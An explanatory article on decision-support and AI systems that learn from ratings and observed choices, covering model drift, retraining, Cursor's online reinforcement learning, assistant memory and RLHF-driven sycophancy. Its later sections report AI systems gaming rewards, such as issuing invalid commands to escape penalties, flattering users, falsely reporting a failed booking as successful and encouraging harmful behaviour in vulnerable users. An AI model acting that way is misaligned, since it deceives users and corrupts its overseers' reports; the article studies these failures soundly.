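# Decision-support systems that learn from human feedback and observed choices: oversight and accountability

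## What does it mean for a decision-support system to learn from people?

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to estimate a patient's risk, employers to rank applicants, and armed forces to sort intelligence. The idea dates from the 1970s, when, according to *Decision Support System*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, Gorry and Scott Morton sorted decisions into those that a computer can take over completely, those that need purely human deliberation, and those that benefit from a computer's help.

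Early systems ran on rules that experts wrote down. ONCOCIN, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, advised on treating patients after a cancer diagnosis. Radovan explains in *Interactions between AI decision support systems and human JDM*, a chapter on judgement and decision-making, that ONCOCIN's designers encoded the rules by hand and hid them behind what looked like a digital version of the clinic's paperwork, with some suggestions already filled in.

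Developers now mostly train such systems on data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe this shift in military software in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), where it also lets developers retrain systems as conditions in the field change. Much of the data records what people have said or done. The system therefore learns from doctors, recruiters or officers, who sometimes don't know they are teaching it and may be few or biased.

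### Advice and decision

The OECD, whose definition of an AI system many governments have borrowed, notes that systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". These are separate properties. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person, and adaptiveness is whether its behaviour changes once it is in use. Wood and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human input at the time, have existed for decades. The early ones were simple and constrained. By contrast, the behaviour of a program that only offers advice may change every day.

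People draw the line between advice and decisions in different places. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some clinical software from its rules for medical devices, on conditions that amount to a strict description of advice. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software may inform or influence a clinician's judgement but may not replace or direct it, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation. Software for urgent decisions fails the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time.

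While the FDA's conditions concern what a product is intended to do, British data-protection law depends on what happens in practice. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says that a decision is "solely" automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most of them had believed they were using decision support, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that a person must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect and must have the authority and competence to change it, so a recruiter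 who glances at a shortlist may well not count as meaningfully involved.

The same ranking program can support one recruiter, who reads the applications near the bottom of the list, and in effect decide for another, who never opens them. If the second recruiter's rejections go into a database as human decisions, and a developer later trains a model on that database, the model will learn from the ranking program's output recorded as a person's decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without enough independent checking, has the same effect but is harder to see. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which brings together regulators from several countries, warns in a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), that over-reliance may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use. An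 override, by contrast, is a recorded decision by a user that departs from the system's recommendation.

### Models, labels and updates

A model is a mathematical formula that turns information about a new case into a prediction. It contains anywhere from a handful to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer collects examples and gives each one a label, the value the model should predict for that case. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the predictions come close to the labels. In this field, "learning" refers to this adjustment and does not imply understanding.

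The label used in training determines what a model predicts. If *x* is the contents of a patient's record and *y* is a label that is either 1 or 0, a well-trained model approximates P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that the label is 1 given that record. The model estimates the chance of a referral if *y* records whether a doctor referred the patient to a surgeon, and the chance of recovery if *y* records whether the patient could walk without pain a year later. A doctor's screen might show either estimate in the same way, as a number between 0 and 1 beside the word "surgery".

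Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between a model and a system is badly drawn. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the structure of the formula), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, a hospital can change its system without changing the model, for instance by lowering the score at which a warning appears. The boundary can also determine who is at fault. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material because components they had built around the model had elicited it.

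The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, separates learning from updating. Learning from new cases may produce a different model, but users see no change until an update puts that model into use. Any checking has to happen between these two steps. A change-control plan is a document, approved in advance, that specifies which changes a system may undergo and how each will be tested.

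A fixed system, which the FDA calls "locked", stays the same until someone releases a new version. An adaptive system learns from new data while in use, which changes its behaviour.

### The source of learning and its timing

Two questions about any system have independent answers: where its behaviour comes from, and when it can change.

A decision-support system's behaviour can come from written rules, as ONCOCIN's did, with no training. It can come from measured outcomes, such as a later heart attack or a death after surgery. It can also come from explicit feedback, which people give to teach or rate a system through ratings, corrections and example answers. Developers of general AI assistants rely heavily on explicit feedback. They ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to score outputs in line with those comparisons, and then train the assistant to produce outputs that score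 highly.

The remaining source is observed choices, which are decisions that people make in the course of their work and that a system then treats as examples. Unlike a rater's explicit feedback, these choices are not meant to teach the system. For example, a doctor refers a patient in order to treat them, and the system learns from the referral incidentally.

In some designs, a person's answer both settles a case and becomes a label for later learning. *Careful Judge* (2026) presents one such method, called CARE, in which a model handles the cases where its estimated risk of error is low and passes the rest to a person. The method depends on the person's answer being right, and its designers call the person an "oracle" who reveals the correct decision. People in most workplaces make mistakes, and a system that treats them as oracles will learn their mistakes along with their knowledge.

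A system may be trained only before deployment, retrained on a schedule, or trained continuously. In its guidance on medical devices, ISO, the international standards body, distinguishes a model that needs retraining after a period of use from one that learns continuously from patient data. The usual reason for retraining is drift, a change in cases, practice or outcomes that makes a trained model less accurate. CARE can learn online, as answers arrive, or it can stop at a checkpoint and go back over all the accumulated answers together, so that the order in which they arrived no longer affects the result.

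The table crosses the two distinctions. Where an entry names no particular system, it describes a type.

| Source of learning | Before deployment only | At scheduled retraining | Continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | ONCOCIN's cancer treatment advice | No training; experts rewrite rules by hand | No training |
| Measured outcomes | Heart-risk score from past heart attacks | Readmission score refitted every year | Glucose forecast adjusted at each reading |
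| Explicit feedback | Assistant trained on raters' comparisons | Assistant retrained on users' ratings | CARE in its online form |
| Observed choices | St George's admissions program | Referral tool retrained every month | Tool adapting to one physician's preferences |

The bottom left cell is the easiest to overlook. A fixed system does not change after release, but everything it does can still come from past human choices, as with the program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to reproduce its selectors' earlier decisions on applicants. A model can also pick up bias from data that does not record individual decisions. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from historically male-dominated data to penalise women. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) uses this case to illustrate bias that is present before a system goes into use.

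The top row also needs a qualification, because the people in charge of a set of rules can watch what users do and rewrite the rules to match, as US immigration officials did with a detention tool that officers kept overriding. The system as a whole then learns from observed choices, although officials make the updates instead of a training program.

### One referral tool in four forms

A clinic that treats chronic low back pain might use software that reads a patient's history, symptom duration and examination findings, then recommends either conservative care, such as physiotherapy, or referral to a surgical specialist. A doctor reviews the recommendation and decides. The FDA gives a nearly identical tool as an example of software on which it does not intend to enforce its device rules. It would still oversee a version for acute pain after an accident, where the patient may need immediate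 treatment.

At first the tool runs on fixed rules. A group of specialists agrees that a patient with more than twelve weeks of pain and weakness in one leg should see a surgeon, and a programmer enters that rule along with thirty others. The same patient record always produces the same advice. A doctor who disagrees with the advice can ask which rule produced it and who wrote that rule, if the developer lets users see the rules.

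Next the developer replaces the rules with a model and asks the clinic's doctors to rate its recommendations on old cases. Twelve volunteer, and training moves the model towards advice that they approve of, with no input from the other doctors. The volunteers know that they are teaching the model, can take their time, and can mark down a common practice that they consider bad. But no patient depends on the rating, and what a doctor endorses on a quiet afternoon may differ from what the same doctor does at the end of a full session of appointments.

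For the third version, the developer trains the model on 20,000 past records instead of ratings, with "referred" or "not referred" as the label. Suppose that, among patients with the same findings, doctors referred 60 in 100 of those who spoke fluent English and 30 in 100 of those who needed an interpreter. If the records include interpreter bookings, or anything closely associated with them, a model that predicts the labels well will score the first group at 0.6 and the second at 0.3. More records of the same kind will only make those figures more precise. If the tool recommends a surgery referral for every score above 0.5, it will recommend one for everybody in the first group and nobody in the second, which is a wider gap than the doctors produced. The developer can then freeze the model and accurately describe it to buyers as a fixed system.

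In the fourth version, the developer retrains the model every month on the latest referrals. If surgical guidelines change, the retrained model will learn the doctors' new practice, while a frozen model would keep recommending the old one. But the retrained model will learn just as readily from the doctors if their practice gets worse. The labels are also different now, because the doctors see the tool's recommendation before making the decision it will learn from. Where they tend to accept the recommendation, next month's data will largely repeat this month's output. This is called a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the data later used to train or judge it.

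Monthly retraining also means that two patients with identical records may receive different advice in March and April, so anyone examining the March decision needs the March model. The IMDRF draft therefore gives particular weight to records of training data and model versions for models that adapt to new data in use.

### Who takes part

Every such tool involves the same roles. The designer chooses what the model should predict, what information it receives and what label it learns from; in the clinic's case, a designer chose "referred" over "recovered". The trainer or rater supplies the feedback or choices the system learns from. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions, here the clinic. The user sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The final role is the person the decision is about,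 such as a patient, an applicant or a detainee.

One person can hold several of these roles. The IMDRF draft recommends that clinicians help choose a model's inputs, label its data and look for bias, and the same clinicians may then use the finished product on their own patients. With monthly retraining, every doctor in the clinic is both a user and a trainer, including those who never agreed to train the system. The clinic buys the system and also supplies the data that determine how next month's version will behave.

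This overlap makes it harder to assign accountability, meaning an identified party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives separate obligations to providers (roughly, the developers) and deployers. The patients also take part because their records are the training data, but they don't choose the label or the doctor whose decision supplies it.

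## What is gained and lost when a system keeps learning after deployment?

An adaptive system can follow changes in patients, working practice and local conditions, while a fixed one goes out of date. But a fixed system is easier to supervise, because its advice is repeatable and the version in use is the one that passed its tests. According to Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, medical regulation developed around fixed products, which makes tracing and oversight simple but rules out rapid change.

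### How a fixed model loses accuracy

A model's predictions can get worse even though its formula stays the same. This drift has many causes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces its record-keeping software, so the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may also move into the area and bring different diseases with them, or a celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it.

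A model can get worse in two respects, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure, the c-statistic or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. For example, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

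EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, shows that a model can keep ranking patients well while its risk estimates become less accurate. Its developers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, 4.1% of patients died in hospital and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. The predicted rate had risen from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. Yet the c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline,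 so a hospital that checked only the ranking would not have noticed that it was giving patients greatly overstated risks.

More elaborate models drift too. Van Calster and colleagues also discuss a set of models for predicting kidney injury, including neural networks. Researchers trained them on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The models still ranked patients by risk fairly well, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became rarer.

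A model can also fit a site badly from the start. EuroSCORE II, developed using data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* covers 1,486 operations from January 2019 to February 2026 at a Latin American heart surgery centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of patients would die, but 7.9% did. Deaths exceeded the prediction in every full year, with no significant trend, so this looks like a poor local fit rather than drift. The original was closer, with 1.5 deaths for every one it predicted, compared with 2.5 for EuroSCORE II, presumably because it generally overestimates risk, which offset part of the centre's higher mortality. A newer release from a central developer isn't necessarily an improvement for a particular hospital.

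### Recalibration, the smallest update

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without retraining it. If *p* is a predicted risk, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds. The developer takes recent cases with known outcomes and estimates two numbers, *a* and *b*, in

logit(*p*_new) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*_old).

The simplest version keeps *b* at 1 and estimates only *a*, the intercept, which moves everybody's risk up or down. Also estimating *b*, the slope, spreads the predictions out or draws them together. For EuroSCORE in 2011, multiplying every patient's odds by 0.35 would have turned a prediction of 7.6% into 2.8%, and one of 20% into about 8%. The order of the patients would not have changed, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks people badly. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, explains that the developer of such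 a model has to re-estimate the weight of some or all of the predictors, or add new ones.

Each of these steps needs more data than the last. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that adjusting the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when recent outcomes were few and the error was mostly uniform. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that just checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The Latin American centre recorded 117 deaths in seven years. It might reasonably adjust an intercept, but refitting a full model every month would mostly fit noise.

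A hospital can check a model frequently but rarely change it, because leaving it alone is often the right choice. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used a statistical procedure to decide whether to leave a model of survival after lung transplants alone, recalibrate it or refit it. Over 24 quarterly checks, the procedure left the model alone 12 times, recalibrated it 7 times and refitted it 5 times.

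Correcting a model with recent data can also make its predictions worse. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that the errors of models that predict clicks on advertisements grow steadily with time. In one test, three models instead predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. A correction based on Sunday's data would have raised the predictions and increased Wednesday's error.

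### How often to retrain

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on retraining schedules in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They used data from 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. The model estimates each child's probability of admission from what a nurse records on arrival. The sum of these probabilities is a forecast of the beds needed that day, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. Williams and colleagues trained the first model on the earliest year of data, then simulated use over the next five years in order, comparing nine retraining schedules with a model they never retrained.

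| Retraining | Average daily error (beds) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every 2 months | 2.88 | 0.841 |
| Every 3 months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Every 6 months | 3.53 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every 2 years | 3.94 | 0.831 |
| Every 3 years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The fixed model failed more suddenly than the averages show. Its error was 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. The patients changed mostly after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave. Again, the fixed model's calibration worsened much more than its ranking. The model retrained weekly was off by 1.8 beds a day in 2024.

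Williams and colleagues conclude that monthly retraining is enough. They call it "non-inferior" to weekly retraining, but they found only no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that any difference is too small to matter. The study covers a single hospital, and nobody used the forecasts. Once staff act on a model's predictions, a feedback loop can start. HealthDay reported on research in which a mortality model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients who will survive, after one retraining.

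The Perth model, like the referral tool, was trained to predict a human decision. Clinicians admitted 19.4% of the children in 2021 and 21.3% in 2023, and a retrained model follows that rise whatever caused it. This is what the hospital wants when forecasting bed demand, but it would be a serious weakness in a tool that advised doctors on whom to admit.

Developers can also update a system in response to measured changes instead of on a fixed schedule. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) sets up a comparison on loan data that includes a policy of updating only when measures of drift or reliability cross a threshold. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for their model, with monthly retraining as a possible minimum. Computing time hardly limits how often they can retrain, since a full retraining takes about five minutes on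 their hardware.

### Continuous learning and the case of Cursor

In continuous learning, collecting data, monitoring performance and updating the model become one ongoing process. Software companies can do this faster than any hospital could. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on how programmers respond to its suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day.

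Their method is reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model towards staying silent when acceptance is less likely than that. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the length of the suggestion and other factors.

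The calculation requires reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version describe suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can train the next, and each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss far fewer.

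Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for any serious decline. In a comparison between versions, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

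Very little of this applies to the back-pain clinic. A programmer reacts to a suggestion almost at once and can reject a bad one with little trouble, but the clinic may wait a year to learn whether a patient recovered. To learn faster, the clinic has to use the doctors' decisions in place of the patients' recovery.

Learning in small steps can also fail when conditions change abruptly. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared a model that is updated slightly after each observation with a method that retrains once enough data has accumulated after the change. On one collection of simulated time series, the average error was 71.75 with small updates and 0.432 with retraining. The gap was modest on other data.

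### What an update can break

An update can remove abilities that a model used to have. In the extreme form, which engineers call "catastrophic forgetting," training on new examples overwrites what the model had learned from old ones. A model that trains only on the latest three years of records has no examples of a disease that last appeared four years ago. Hatherley cites research showing that even adding training data can lower overall accuracy or worsen results for the group the model already serves worst.

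Composer's training reward, for example, depended partly on the quality of the model's edits and included no penalty for code the model didn't write. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Earlier, they had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Both faults came from the way Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward, and such a fault can spread quickly when a new version comes out every few hours.

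Updates can also make copies of the same product give different results. Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals, each of which updates its copy of a diagnostic system on its own patients. The doctor enters the same findings at both and gets two different diagnoses. The Latin American heart centre would be right to recalibrate EuroSCORE II for its own patients, but the same patient would then have one predicted risk there and another elsewhere. A hospital could also no longer learn much about its own copy from a test of another hospital's.

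Updates can also undermine what users have learned from experience about when to trust a tool. Suppose an update raises the number of cases a system gets right from 900 to 920 in 1,000. The same gain could come from correcting 20 errors and changing nothing else, or from correcting 60 and introducing 40 new ones in cases where doctors had learned to rely on the tool. Hatherley reports 2019 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint accuracy of people and systems. Accuracy recovered once users had adjusted, but a doctor who sees only a few relevant patients between monthly updates may never catch up.

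Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, an approach called update compatibility, or by showing users how the old and new versions differ on a case. Hatherley argues that both remedies have significant limits.

### Tests and records that go out of date

Test results for a fixed system also go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues call a single validation study "only a snapshot" of one place and period, and EuroSCORE's tests from 1999 were a poor guide to its accuracy in 2011, although nobody had changed the formula. With an adaptive system, the software changes as well as the patients. Gilbert and colleagues point out that conventional follow-up of a medical device typically takes months or years to gather enough patients after a change. A clinic that retrains its system every month will have replaced each version before that evidence is available.

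The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, a research project on frequently updated models, acknowledges that fresh test data for every version may be impractical. One part of the project looks for ways to reuse a single test set, but repeated attempts make it more likely that some update will pass by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the developer submits 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A change-control plan can specify the tests in advance, but the statistical method still has to account for the number of attempts.

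An investigator reconstructing a past decision needs the patient's record as it stood that day, the software's settings and, for an adaptive system, the version then running. Keeping every version is manageable for a clinic with twelve a year, but a system updated as often as Tab, without interruption, would produce more than 4,000 a year. Operators who keep old versions can also restore one if an update causes problems.

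### Assistants that adapt through memory

General AI assistants can adapt to a user while the parameters, or weights, of the underlying model stay fixed. The assistant stores notes about the user and adds relevant ones to the model's input when the user asks something new.

ChatGPT originally relied on a list of saved memories, but in April 2025 it also began to draw on all of a user's past conversations (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). A redesign in June 2026 lets it revise memories as time passes (Android Authority, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, 2026), and OpenAI gives users a summary that they can read and correct. Users seldom choose which memories are saved. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Zannettou (2026) analysed 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a user's request.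 About 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had revealed.

Memory can make answers less accurate. *PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as letting a user's stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should not depend on them. A doctor who once remarked that surgery rarely helps back pain might, months later, get an answer that leans against surgery for a patient who needs it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested for this with artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, the models agreed with the user's errors more when they used memory than when they were given the full earlier conversation. The step that extracts memories accounted for much of the increase, perhaps because a short note keeps the user's claim and drops the discussion around it.

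A test on a new account with no memories covers a system that few regular users have. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests how a model uses retrieved memories, including whether it disregards those that are out of date or irrelevant. Researchers can also test real accounts. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions about the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Answers vary by chance even when nothing has changed, and the repeats let researchers separate that variation from the effect of memory.

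Old answers are even harder to reconstruct. Information that ChatGPT derives from past chats can change over time, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Someone investigating advice six months later could have the exact model that produced it but lack the stored information that shaped it.

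## How does a system learn from ratings and instructions, and whose judgement does it take on?

The explicit feedback that shapes general AI assistants includes example answers and ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses both to train ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that already predicts text and trains it on ideal responses from people or existing models. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is instruction by example. The company then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely. Ratings are useful because people can often recognise the better of two answers more quickly than they could write a good one.

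### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

Suppose the developer of the back-pain tool adds an assistant that answers doctors' questions in words. One rater's seven out of ten may be another's five, so the developer shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. A reward model then has to turn these choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

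P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If 9 of the clinic's 12 volunteers prefer A, the formula has to produce 0.75, so A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose the volunteers also prefer B to a third answer, C, 60% of the time, so B's score is about 0.4 higher than C's. A's score is then about 1.5 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. In practice the reward model is a large model, which the developer fits to many thousands of comparisons so that it can score answers that no rater has seen.

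The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

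Suppose answer A agrees with a doctor's mistaken belief, answer B corrects it, and the untrained assistant gives A 30% of the time and B 70%. With β at 1, the odds of A triple and its probability rises to 56%. The probability rises to 79% with β at 2 and 92% with β at 3. At β = 3, the assistant gives the correction only 8% of the time, although a quarter of the volunteers preferred it. The developer's choice of β determined how far the volunteers' preference for A changed the assistant's answers.

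A thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides less information than a comparison between answers, because the user judges one answer on its own. Some training methods can use these ratings directly. But a thumbs-down doesn't show which sentence was wrong, and *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that current training mostly relies on this kind of coarse feedback on whole answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake than to responses that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses of each kind, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses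 made the result agree with the error more often where agreement had scored higher, and made it more accurate where correction had scored higher. Training on ratings therefore strengthens whichever tendency the scores reward, which isn't always flattery.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, since somebody with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give are a risky source of training data, and so are doctors' ratings of advice about their own patients.

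### Approval comes before the outcome

A rater usually judges advice before anyone knows how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping chatbot to measure the harm this can do. They trained one version on satisfaction ratings given at the end of the conversation by a language model standing in for human raters. They trained a second on ratings the stand-in gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

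Next they recruited 200 participants, gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and hid the products' features so that participants had to ask the chatbot about them. Participants rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
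|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Satisfaction after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An immediate survey would have rated the worse chatbot slightly higher. That chatbot earned its ratings partly by telling shoppers that products had features they lacked. The result comes from one artificial task in which the truth emerged within minutes. At the back-pain clinic, recovery may take a year, so a doctor who rates advice on the afternoon of the appointment records only whether it seemed sensible.

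People may also approve of advice that makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model, which agrees with or flatters the user too readily, made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more, as Cheng and colleagues had reported in a 2025 preprint. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

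### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI scores responses using many weighted signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

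The company gave no weights, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1.5 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreeing answer wins by 0.25. The primary signal still scores the correction 1 point higher, so the change in weights alone reverses the result, even if nobody at the company decided that flattery is desirable.

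OpenAI had checked the update in three relevant ways:

- **Offline tests**, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **User trials** gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their reactions and usage with those of people on the old one. Users seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

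OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which training had already pushed the model to earn. Good results in the trial therefore partly reflected what the model had been trained to do. The expert testers were the only independent source of judgement, but they had only an impression to weigh against the trial's numbers.

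A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, which the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), gives a less flattering history. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, the version that did best in the trials, known internally as "HH", won because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned before release that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company gave more weight to users' reactions than to its own experts.

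By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a release even when trial results look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

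### What researchers now blame for sycophancy

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had described the danger five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book travel, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users gave low ratings to reports of errors and could not see the tool. After training, the model reported that the booking had succeeded.

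In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The 2% were fairly easy for the model to identify, because the researchers had written gullibility or dependence into those users' descriptions. Still, the harm would barely change an average over all users, and a small trial might include almost none of the people affected.

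By late 2026, researchers disagreed about how much of the sycophancy in ordinary assistants comes from ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that people often attribute it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but that some earlier work found it in models trained only to predict text, and other work failed to replicate that finding.

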